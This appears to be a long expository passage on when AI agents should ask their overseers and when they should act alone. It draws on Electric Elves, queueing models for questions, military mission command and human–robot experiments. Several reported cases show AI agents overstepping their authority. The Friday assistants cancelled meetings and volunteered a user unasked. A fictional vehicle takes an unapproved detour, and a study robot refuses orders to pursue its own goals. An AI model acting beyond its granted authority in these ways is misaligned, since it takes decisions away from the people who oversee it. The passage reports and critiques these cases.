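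These workers were in the position of a commander deciding how much autonomy to give. The manager may keep a decision for herself because she wrongly thinks she is better at it, so she may want the agent to take less autonomy than would give her the best results. The agent still has to estimate what she wants, but it can tell her how often each of them has been right about similar contracts and ask whether that changes her mind.

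The commander's own view of her accuracy is still useful evidence. When workers in the second experiment kept an image, they were right 87% of the time if they had reported the highest of four levels of certainty, and 43% of the time if they had reported the lowest. The agent should therefore give some weight to "I'm sure", but less on difficult questions, which are the ones it is most likely to bring to her. It may learn more by asking for something she can supply only if she knows, such as where the current price list came from.

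The 87% overstates what an agent could expect from asking a busy person. The researchers combined the classifier's answers with those of people who had labelled all 100 images anyway, so the classifier never had to interrupt anyone or wait for an answer. The classifier was also unusually good at judging its own accuracy. When the researchers lowered the images' resolution, its accuracy fell to 54%. Sharing the work with people still raised accuracy by nine percentage points at the best threshold, although the people got only 48% right on their own.

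### The office assistants that stopped waiting

Electric Elves was a system of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily routine in 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. It reached users through their workstations, mobile phones or handheld Palm computers, some of which had satellite positioning so that Friday could follow their movements. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains that users usually had the information Friday needed, but Friday couldn't keep interrupting them to get it.

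The first version of Friday learned when to ask its users by using their earlier answers. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching rules), one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to act alone.

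Early tests went well, but if Friday had learned to leave a decision to the user, it waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues turned up to meetings and sat there, not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if it heard nothing for five minutes. Once the system was running around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from past examples.
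- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's own Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

A user who says "yes, decide this alone next time" has answered for one situation, and the agent has to guess which later situations are similar enough for that answer to apply. The time limit added a different error, because Friday had the same authority when a user was away from their desk for five minutes as when a user had told it to go ahead.

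### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, rather than make a single choice between asking and acting. They write H for handing the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding itself, and D for a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means asking the user and deciding alone if there is no reply within five minutes, which is what the second version of Friday always did. HDA means asking, allowing more time if there is no reply, and deciding alone if there is still none.

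The agent compares strategies by their expected utility, using four estimates: how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to have replied by a given time, how much harm the delay does, and what it costs to buy time. For a strategy of asking, waiting until time *T* and then deciding alone, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(*t*) × [Q(human) − W(*t*)] d*t* + P(no reply by *T*) × [Q(agent) − W(*T*)]

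P(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, Q is the quality of a decision, and W is the penalty for waiting that long. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where no reply does.

In the contracts example, suppose the manager's decision would be worth 10 points and the agent's own 4. She is at her desk and has a 50% chance of replying in any hour. Waiting an hour therefore gives the agent an even chance of a decision that is 6 points better, an average gain of 3 points. The loss from each further hour of delay doubles as the deadline approaches.

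| Hour of waiting | Expected gain from the wait | Cost of the wait | Best choice if she hasn't replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| Second | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| Third | 3 | 4 | Decide alone |

The agent should ask, wait two hours and then decide, which is worth 6.5 points, compared with 4 for deciding immediately. If the manager is travelling and has only a 10% chance of replying each hour, the gain from waiting is 0.6, and the agent shouldn't wait at all. Where a question reaches someone can make that much difference. Electric Elves users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation, but an hour on a Palm. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

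The agent takes the decision back because the penalty for each extra hour of waiting grows. If every hour carried the same 2-point penalty, waiting one more hour would always be worth it, and the agent should leave the decision with the manager indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues prove this more generally for penalties that don't accelerate and a constant chance of reply, provided the agent was right to hand over the decision in the first place. At a meeting the penalty climbs quickly as people sit waiting, so the researchers predicted that Friday should usually end up deciding for itself.

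The agent could also ask for more time. Suppose that after two hours without a reply it can ask the suppliers for an extension, which carries a penalty of 1 point and sets the rising penalty for delay back by two hours. From then on, the extension and another two-hour wait are worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, compared with 4 for deciding at once. If a second extension also carried a penalty of 1 point, the same calculation would favour asking for it, and then for a third. The Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times made this mistake because it ignored the growing nuisance to everyone else. If the penalty for the second extension is 3 points because the suppliers are losing patience, the extension is worth only 3.5, and the agent should decide. In the redesigned Friday, the penalty grew with each postponement and a fourth was not allowed. Extra time is most useful when a reply is moderately likely.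 It adds little if the commander nearly always answers quickly or hardly ever answers.

The redesigned Friday recalculated its plan as circumstances changed. It used a Markov decision process, a model that gives the best action for every state the agent might be in, given what is likely to happen next. For a meeting, the state included the user's location, the time and any reply so far, and there were 2,800 possible states. Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for about ten users. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. These counts don't measure how often users would have made the same decisions.

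This model, too, is mainly about getting a good decision in time. A preference for being consulted comes in separately, through rules that users set themselves. Some users barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user who knew they would always answer when in their office could also require Friday to ask whenever they were there at the time of a meeting. Friday then looked for the best plan that broke none of the rules. Such rules suit people who know their limits in advance, and they save the agent from inferring those limits from a few past answers. But Friday assumed that any reply it received was correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, it planned on the user arriving 15 minutes late, even though they might arrive later.

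### Several agents and one manager

The more agents a manager oversees, the less time she has for each. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents, each working on its own task and lacking one piece of information. In the paper's main example, a manager has delegated several purchases, and an agent may not know the longest delivery time she will accept. The agent might find the answer in the records of earlier orders, or it might have to ask her.

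In each time period, an agent can search the records or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, such as calculating the full cost of each supplier's offer. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The manager is available in each period with probability *a*, and when she is available, she can answer one question. A central program decides what every agent does and which question the manager sees.

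There are four costs. Each unfinished task incurs a delay cost *w* per period, which is higher for urgent tasks. Each search costs *c*. The interruption cost has two parts, κ for notifying the manager of a question and η for the time she spends answering it. Separating them matters because if the agent withdraws a question in time, the manager incurs only κ.

A failed search makes the next one less promising, since it suggests that the records don't contain the answer. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

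q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

If *p* is 0.3 and α is 0.8, the first search has a 0.24 chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search's chance drops to about 0.063, and after two, to 0.013. A thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that there is nothing to find, so the agent should soon stop searching and rely on the manager.

How soon the agent should stop searching depends on which other costs a successful search would save. If the agent has finished its other work and sent its question, it should keep searching while the manager is unavailable as long as q(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) is greater than *c*. Here η is the cost of her answer and *w*/*a* is the cost of the expected wait for her, which is 1/*a* periods. If the agent has not yet asked, a successful search also saves the cost of the notification. The agent should ask immediately and search while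 it waits if that cost is low, but search for longer before asking if it is very high.

### Why a busy agent may ask earlier

Wang and colleagues show that an agent sometimes shouldn't put off its question even when it has plenty of other work. Suppose there is an even chance that the records hold the answer, one search settles whether they do, and the manager is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, and the other three costs are 1 each.

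An agent with no other work should search first. Searching first has an expected cost of 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first, because the search may make it unnecessary to ask the manager. If the agent has one unit of other work, asking first has a slightly lower expected cost, at 3.55 compared with 3.6. The manager can then answer while the agent works, whereas searching would take the agent away from that work. If the manager turns out to be unavailable, the agent searches, and withdraws the question if the search succeeds.

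The saving is small, and it demands more of the manager's attention, because the probability that she has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined, an extra unit of work also raised the number of answers the best policy required from her. They conclude that nobody should judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. For the contracts, the agent should ask about the length of the renewals while it still has prices to compare, rather than finish everything else and then sit idle.

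### Which question comes first

Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions, no score based only on each question's own task, such as its urgency, always ranks them in the best order to show the manager. In their example, the manager is always available, and a single search finds any answer that the records contain. Purchase A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4, and has a 75% chance of an answer in the records. Purchase B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.

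If those are the only two, she should deal with A first, at a total expected cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135 for starting with B. If there is also a purchase C, with a delay cost of 0.5 and no answer in the records, she should start with B, at a total expected cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650 for starting with A. While she answers B, A's agent searches and will probably succeed, leaving her free to deal with C next. A score would have to rank A above B in the first case and below it in the second, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

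The best order can be calculated by considering every combination of states the tasks might be in, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if that task had the manager to itself, and then the lowest expected cost of every pair of tasks if they shared her. The difference is the price of sharing her attention:

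price(*i*, *j*) = cost of *i* and *j* sharing her − cost of *i* alone − cost of *j* alone

If two agents can only wait for the manager, the added penalty is the less urgent task's delay penalty per period multiplied by the number of extra periods it waits. For example, if the two tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period and the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the added penalty is 2.

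The policy estimates the future cost of the tasks by adding each task's separate cost and a further cost for each pair of tasks. In each period it compares plans for which agents should ask, search or work, and which question the commander should answer if she is free. It picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost, then repeats the process once the outcome is known. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their information. When no search can succeed, so that every answer must come from the commander, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

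Wang and colleagues compared the policy with simpler ones on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the true optimum. "Each task alone" in the table below is the same policy without the prices.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Each task alone | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
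| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

Costs were 18% to 31% lower under the pairwise policy than under the three common rules. Most of that improvement came from weighing whether to search, ask or work for each task, since the policy without prices also came close to the optimum. The prices matter more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations with 48 tasks sharing one person, they reduced costs by 12.1% on average.

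### The trial with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues also had agents running on a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchases in groups of four. Each agent had four suppliers and had to choose the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been told. A search gave it six documents, which included the real limit only if the search succeeded. The other documents were decoys, such as old drafts and requirements for different purchases. A script played the manager and always gave the right limit.

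The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though in one it tied with two other policies. When the manager was always available and the cost of searching was high, the best plan was to ask every question, so the prices made no difference. The prices helped most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. In that setting, the policy's average cost was 11.2% lower than that of treating each task alone, although the results varied widely, with only ten groups of tasks per setting.

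In that setting, a first search had a 0.24 chance of success. Even for an agent with no other work, the expected saving was only 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25) = 1.08, too little to justify searching for its own benefit alone. Under the pairwise policy, the agents still searched 3.6 times per group, because each success left the manager free to help another agent. They asked her 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

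The agents made no mistakes in extracting quotes, calculating costs or choosing suppliers, and they always recognised whether a search had found the real limit. The trial therefore tested the scheduling, but not what happens when an agent mistakes an old draft for the current requirement. The model excludes this mistake by assuming that every answer and every successful search is correct, and its agents never act on a guess.

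The model also assumes that the probabilities are known, including how often the manager is available. When Wang and colleagues gave the pairwise policy wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases, its average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74%. Individual cases did worse, by up to 10.3%. The largest errors came from underestimating the manager's availability, and in those cases the policy without prices did better. Real managers also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, whereas the model gives them one question at a time at random moments.

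All the missing information in these tests concerned the task. An agent could in principle use the same model to decide whether to ask "May I send these myself?", but the assumption about searches would be much harder to defend. A current order form can establish a delivery limit, but twenty past approvals in the manager's email don't establish whether she wants to approve the next letter herself. An agent that counted those approvals as a successful search would drop a question that only she could answer.

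## Military practice: intent, limits and back-briefs

If the manager stated in her instruction how much autonomy the agent has, it wouldn't have to guess from past approvals. Armies train officers to do this, because a subordinate in battle often can't ask. Under mission command, the commander gives a short statement of the mission's purpose and desired end state, called the commander's intent, and sets limits. The subordinate chooses the method. The US Army has described the purpose of mission command as "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". Disciplined initiative means acting without waiting for orders, but only to serve that intent and within the limits.

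The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Its best-known general, Helmuth von Moltke, taught that doing nothing was worse than choosing the wrong means. In the terms of the decision models, he set a low threshold for acting across the whole army, so officers didn't have to work out each commander's preference from scratch.

### How an order states autonomy

The manager might write her instruction as a mission order: "Make sure no supplier stops delivering after Friday. Reliability matters more to me than price. Send any renewal that costs up to 3% more than last year, and bring me the rest with a recommendation." The first two sentences describe the task, and the third sets how much the agent may do alone. The purpose also affects autonomy. If a supplier goes bankrupt on Wednesday, renewing its contract is pointless, and the agent knows from the purpose that it should start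 looking for a replacement, but it still doesn't know whether it may sign with one.

Officers often write such orders badly. In *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder (2017) cites an analysis of 97 intent statements. They ranged from 21 to 484 words and often ignored the army's own guidance. A common fault is to prescribe the method. During training, one brigade commander wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify his unit's mission. The brigade commander named one job and said that if it went wrong, another unit wouldn't get through. That answer was arguably a clearer statement of intent than his written one.

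Holder also describes an experiment that compared two kinds of intent statement. Some listed the commander's preferred courses of action, while others gave priorities for choosing between courses of action, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Subordinates interpreted the priorities more consistently and adapted better with them. A priority such as "reliability matters more than price" should therefore help an agent in more situations than an instruction such as "renew with the middle supplier".

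### What a back-brief tests

In a back-brief, a subordinate restates the order and plan to the senior commander. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, part of an officers' course, the commander uses it to find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between the two officers' plans. A subordinate who has misunderstood an order can still answer "yes" when asked if it is clear, but presenting a plan is much more likely to reveal the misunderstanding.

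But a commander can check only what the agent includes in its back-brief. If the agent tells the manager, "I'll renew nine contracts and replace two suppliers", she can correct its view of the task. She learns how much autonomy it thinks it has only if it adds, "I'll send the nine without showing you, and I won't sign with the new suppliers until you approve." The second statement is more useful when the agent is unsure of its autonomy.

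*Types of Rehearsals*, an old US Army guide, recommends back-briefs for clarifying the commander's intent but says they reveal fewer problems with the plan than physically rehearsing it. It reports as a problem that 38% of task forces at the army's training centres used back-briefs as their only form of rehearsal.

### An imagined evacuation

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies mission command to machines and illustrates the idea with a fictional story about an invented uncrewed ground vehicle. The story shows what the paper proposes but does not test whether it works.

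A soldier is badly wounded, and the threat of missiles keeps aircraft away. The commander orders the vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take him to surgery. It offers three routes:

- The fastest crosses open ground and carries the highest risk of detection.
- An off-road route under trees carries a moderate risk, but debris may block it.
- A steep, narrow route is the best hidden, but it is slow and could exhaust the vehicle's energy.

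The vehicle also estimates the journey time, the chance of detection and the chance of a breakdown. The commander explores some trade-offs, such as how speed would affect detection, and chooses the second route. He tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and sets two reporting conditions. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, and it must notify him with a recommendation if leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. The vehicle then back-briefs the mission, the route and the main constraints.

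The vehicle asks about the task by offering the commander routes, and it learns from his choice how to trade speed against safety. It never asks how much autonomy it has, but the commander specifies this anyway in the reporting conditions, which make him an observer on the five-role scale until the vehicle reaches a limit. Because he chooses the route himself, he also gives the vehicle less freedom than a textbook mission order would.

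On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and informs the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway and sends a second message saying so. The commander hears of the detour partway through and approves it.

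Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative one would expect from a human subordinate. But the commander's order didn't cover what to do if the vehicle couldn't reach him. "Notify me with a recommendation" might mean that the vehicle should wait for his decision, or only that he wants to know. The soldier was in stable condition, so waiting, or driving back into radio range, wasn't obviously wrong. The vehicle guessed how much autonomy the commander wanted, and the commander in the story happens to agree with the guess. It could have avoided guessing by asking one more question in its back-brief: "If I can't reach you, should I take a longer route or wait?"

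### When the plan fails

Lawrence Shattuck ran an experiment, which Holder summarises, to test how well human subordinates cope when the situation no longer fits their orders. Four US Army battalions took part, each with a battalion commander and four company commanders. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write his own order, including his intent. His company commanders then spent a week writing their orders and briefed them back to him.

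Each company commander then received two reports on the imaginary battle. In one, he could no longer complete his assigned task but could still achieve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, he had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander had already said what he would expect in each case, and he compared that with what the company commander chose to do.

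The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53%) as matching their intent. Three of those matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he expected, but he thought they were along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches (34%), which is the better measure of how well the company commanders understood the intent. A manager might care more about whether she can accept what her agent did, and the 53% figure measures that.

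The company commanders who succeeded started by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent statement. Some misread the information they had, and some understood a term such as "delay" differently from their battalion commander. Asking about autonomy wouldn't have fixed these misunderstandings. Other failures did concern autonomy, because officers held back when their commander wanted them to act. A few wouldn't act without more information, and some kept to their assigned mission even when an event nearby put the larger aim at risk.

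Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders did no better, though their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. With only 16 company commanders, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from familiarity.

All of these officers had given a back-brief, and most of their responses still failed the stricter test. The experiment had no comparison group without back-briefs, so it can't show how much they helped. But a back-brief normally describes what the subordinate will do if events go as expected, and a subordinate most needs to understand the commander's intent when something unexpected happens.

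Shattuck proposed turning the experiment into training. A battalion's second-in-command writes three to five reports in which the plan has failed, or succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent still applies. The commander and his subordinates are each filmed reasoning aloud about what the subordinates should do, and then watch the recordings together. They look for differences in reasoning even where their decisions agree, since this could reveal decisions that matched only by luck. Shattuck also urged commanders to explain how they reach their decisions and to give more detailed instructions to subordinates who need them. He expected the training to bring a dramatic improvement but reported no test of it.

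An agent can borrow the method by asking about a few possible failures in advance. It might ask, "If a supplier wants 10% more, should I accept, refuse or leave it for you?" From the answer, it learns both what the manager prefers and how much it may decide alone. She can't review every possible failure, so the agent should choose those that are reasonably likely and where it is unsure what she would want.

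### What the order leaves out

Holder concludes that a statement of intent alone is not enough, even for people. Soldiers also have the rest of the order, which describes the situation, the plan, the supplies and the communications. They rely too on implicit intent, the unwritten expectations and values they have absorbed from years of military life. People who share less of this background need more explicit instructions to reach the same understanding.

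A robot shares very little implicit knowledge with its commander. Holder did not expect robots to use much of it in the near term and proposed giving them explicit rules instead, such as always putting casualties first. But writing out everything a robot needs could take the commander more work than the robot saves. The robot could reduce that work by asking questions, since the commander would only have to supply what was missing. However, Holder points out that the robot would first have to recognise that it needed to ask and know what to ask about.

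How much background a robot needs depends on how much freedom it has. Holder ranks seven types of behaviour, from carrying an object between two points to working towards an end state without regular human input. In the fifth type, the robot can abandon its assigned task for a more urgent one that nobody gave it, such as recovering a casualty. To do this, it needs to know how its commander ranks tasks that the order doesn't mention.

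*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), also from the Army Research Laboratory, gives an example of implicit knowledge. A person told to "put a glass of water down" looks for a table and asks only if there is no obvious place for it. People can often anticipate what a teammate wants because they have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks and intends. Barnes and colleagues say that agents lack this ability and that human teams are only a metaphor for teams of people and agents.

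Both reports predate today's language models, which would have little trouble with the glass. These models can also read every army manual, but Holder distinguishes between reading doctrine and living within it. A model may still misinterpret what this manager means by "sort out", even if it can explain what managers usually mean by it.

Barnes and colleagues describe one way to make up for missing background. In a planning system called IMPACT, a human operator sets priorities, such as speed, and the software proposes plans and shows how well each one meets them. The operator can then change the priorities or choose another plan. The display works like a back-brief, because if a slow plan scores highly for speed, the operator knows that the software has misunderstood. But the display mainly checks whether the software has understood the task. The software would need to tell the operator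 separately which steps it intended to take alone.

### How far the analogy holds

Hepworth and colleagues considered which principles of mission command apply to machines and compared their answers with Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
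| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They base the more optimistic answers partly on advances in AI and partly on their own story, in which the vehicle behaves as they intended. The story can show that the principles make sense for a machine, but it can't show that a machine can follow them. They concede that researchers have not yet defined what it means for a machine to understand a mission, let alone measured it.

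They argue that the commander can have confidence in the vehicle even though it can't trust him in return. His confidence comes from months of training, evaluation and certification for this kind of mission. A general-purpose agent that gets a new kind of job every day has no equivalent record, so its commander has less reason to grant it the same freedom.

The two "yes" answers also oversimplify risk acceptance. An officer who exceeds a limit has to answer for it afterwards, and so has a personal reason to judge carefully whether the commander would approve. A machine can calculate a risk and act on it without having to answer for the result. Hepworth and colleagues keep responsibility with the human chain of command, so if the detour had killed the soldier, the commander would have had to answer for a decision he didn't make. He therefore has good reason to set tighter limits for a machine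 than for an equally skilled officer.

The autonomy that an order or manual grants may not be what the commander wants. In an article published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, a US military base, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice can differ so much from doctrine. An officer who has seen a colleague punished for using initiative knows to check before relying on an order that grants wide autonomy. An agent that has only read the order lacks that experience, so it has more reason to ask, "Would you really be happy for me to send these without you?"

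## Experiments with people and robots

Researchers can study what people will tolerate from a robot by putting them in charge of one and varying when it asks questions and when it acts alone. The robots in these experiments mostly ask about the task rather than how much autonomy to take. People's reactions are still relevant to autonomy, because a question can change what the commander knows and what she thinks the robot is willing to do.

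### Choosing a question by entropy

Suppose a person tells a robot to "put the box on the shelf", and the robot sees two boxes and two shelves. It could ask about either. Deits, Tellex and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, have the robot ask the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

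entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum is over the objects the words might refer to, and *p* is the probability of each one. If the two boxes are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If the robot is 90% sure which shelf the person means, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it is certain, the entropy is 0. If the person answers correctly, asking about the box removes 1 bit of uncertainty and asking about the shelf removes 0.47, so the robot should ask about the box.

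The same calculation helps choose the form of the question. With four equally likely boxes, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "Which box?" removes all 2 bits, while "Do you mean this one?" removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is probably no, which leaves three boxes.

The robot understood commands more accurately when it asked questions chosen this way than when it asked nothing, and it needed fewer questions than with simpler strategies such as asking at random. The improvement came entirely from working out what the words referred to, and the robot learned nothing about how much it could decide alone.

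A designer could treat desired autonomy as one more unknown, but entropy is a poor guide to whether to ask about it, because it doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake. In the contracts example, the agent was 70% sure that the manager wanted it to finish the job alone, which is an entropy of 0.88 bits. If it were also evenly split between one-year and two-year renewals, an entropy of 1 bit, then minimising entropy would lead it to ask about the length first. Yet a reliable answer about autonomy was worth 2.8 points, while the length hardly matters if the manager is going to read the drafts anyway. Entropy is also highest at even odds, whereas the value of information in that example was highest when the agent was 87.5% sure. Minimising entropy makes more sense for a robot whose possible mistakes are about equally bad.

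### A robot that stopped taking orders

In Hepworth and colleagues' story, a vehicle that can't reach its commander takes a detour, and he happens to approve. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, tested how real people react when a robot acts on its own judgement.

Ten students each worked with a robot on an imaginary planet. The student searched a room for boxes of a particular colour and solved the multiplication problem inside each one. Each problem stood for measuring a rock. The robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes, and a team that transmitted nothing failed outright. The robot was a simulation on a large screen, but the students were meant to believe it was a real robot in an identical room. A hidden assistant typed whatever the student said, so that nobody would mistake a refusal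 for a speech-recognition error.

Every student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with a robot that could also act alone. The second robot had three goals: to obey commands, to find a signal and to transmit the data. It ranked them by priority:

priority = (expected benefit − costs) × urgency

Obeying commands had a constant priority of (1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600. For transmitting, the benefit minus the costs was 1,600, and the urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 during the run. Transmitting therefore took priority over obeying after about 195 seconds, and the robot would then start transmitting even without an order. It started looking for a signal by itself after 150 seconds. The robot announced these changes of plan and gave a reason when it refused an order, for example that it couldn't stop because it was trying to find a transmission location.

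The table shows the averages. Students gave the ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

| | Robot that could act alone | Robot that only followed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions in three runs | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Helpful" | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| "Appeared to make its own decisions" | 7.8 | 3.8 |
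| "Acted like a member of the team" | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| "Annoying" | 2.7 | 4.8 |

When the robot could act alone, the teams transmitted their data far more often. The students gave about a third fewer commands but didn't get through more problems. They may have solved the problems more accurately and found the robot less annoying, but with ten students, both differences could be due to chance.

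Nine of the ten students gave the more autonomous robot an order it refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that never refused. The obedient robot's score of 4.7 is odd. Perhaps students considered a command disobeyed whenever it didn't get them what they wanted.

This suggests that people can be happy with a robot that takes more autonomy than they gave it, at least when everyone knows the goal and the robot explains itself. But the students may have liked the robot's success rather than its autonomy, since the robot that waited for orders failed in most of its runs. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned another experiment with a robot that acts on its own but performs badly. They also thought people might be much less relaxed about a disobedient robot if it were in the same room as them.

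The students also gave their ratings afterwards. A manager may be glad that the renewals went out and still want the agent to ask next time. People can notice a robot's autonomy without wanting it. *Toward RAPS* (2024) presents a questionnaire for measuring how autonomous a robot seems and reports a first trial with 76 people. People could agree with items such as "The robot makes its own choices" whether they approve or are alarmed.

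### Questions the robot can already answer

A robot that needs fewer commands lets its commander concentrate on other work, but she may then lose track of what it is doing. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, propose a remedy called performative autonomy. The robot acts as if it were capable of less autonomy than it is, by asking questions it believes it can already answer. These questions are meant to maintain the commander's situation awareness, which is her grasp of what is happening around the robot and what is likely to happen next.

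In their first experiment, 264 online workers watched a simulated robot carry cargo around the International Space Station for eight minutes. Meanwhile, they did a memory task, typing the current number in a series, the previous one or the one before that, depending on the difficulty. Every 80 seconds, the robot found an obstacle in the berth meant for its cargo. It always had the best solution. For one group, it carried out the solution silently. For another, it proposed the solution and asked for a yes or no. For a third, it asked which of several options to choose. These groups roughly correspond to the observers, approvers and consultants among Feng and colleagues' five roles.

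Every 100 seconds, the screen went blank and participants had to say which of three berths was blocked. Those with the silent robot were right 44% of the time, not far above the 33% they could expect from guessing. The figure was 60% with yes-or-no questions and 62% with a choice of options. The benefit didn't depend on how hard the memory task was.

Participants also rated their mental workload from 1 to 5. The hardest memory task raised the average from 2.6 to 3.9, but the robot's questions made no noticeable difference. Roy and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.04 for the effect of the questions on workload, which means the data were about 25 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. However, the robot asked only about once every 80 seconds, and more frequent questions might well have been a burden.

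These questions had no value under the value-of-information calculation because the robot already had enough information to choose an action. But that calculation covers a single decision and treats the commander's knowledge as fixed. A question that keeps her informed may make her later answers more reliable.

The contracts example shows how that could matter. Without asking, the agent expected 6.6 points. An answer from a careless manager was worth only 0.84 points, less than the 1 point lost by interrupting her, so the agent shouldn't ask. Suppose an earlier question, whose answer changes nothing, would get her thinking about the contracts and make her next answer perfectly reliable. The agent would then expect 7.4 points: 9.4 minus 2 for the two interruptions. Asking both questions is better than asking neither, although the first would fail the usual test. The numbers are invented, and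 nobody has measured whether an unnecessary question improves later answers by anywhere near that much.

A statement might also work. The silent robot told participants nothing about the blocked berth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of being told about the problem. Roy and colleagues suspect that questions make people think more deeply than statements do, but acknowledge they didn't test this. If a statement works as well, the agent could tell the manager, "I'm putting all eleven on one-year terms", without pretending to need her help.

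### When the robot is wrong

The second experiment, with 318 online workers, used a robot whose estimate of its own reliability was too high. It sometimes misidentified which berth was blocked, and it chose the wrong place for its cargo at least three times out of five. The effect on awareness now depended on the kind of question and the difficulty of the memory task.

| How the robot behaved | Awareness with the easiest memory task | Awareness with the hardest memory task |
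|---|---|---|
| Acted silently | 59% | 38% |
| Asked for a yes or no | 34% | 38% |
| Asked which option to choose | 53% | 57% |

With the hardest memory task, asking people to choose between options helped, but asking for a yes or no didn't. With the easiest, people who got yes-or-no questions were less aware than those whose robot said nothing. At the middle level, there were no clear differences. Again, the questions had no noticeable effect on the workload people reported.

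People also answered more accurately and quickly when they had options to choose from. They directed the robot to the right action 78% of the time, compared with 54% for yes-or-no questions, and took 8.7 seconds on average instead of 15.9. Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question takes more thought, because people have to find the best option themselves and then compare it with the robot's. If the robot is wrong, they also have to reject its proposal before they can choose another, and may pause to decide how to respond to the mistake. Or the proposals may have misled some people about which berth was blocked.

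The experiment didn't measure how well the silent robot did. But that robot would have been wrong at least 60% of the time, so even the yes-or-no questions probably prevented some errors.

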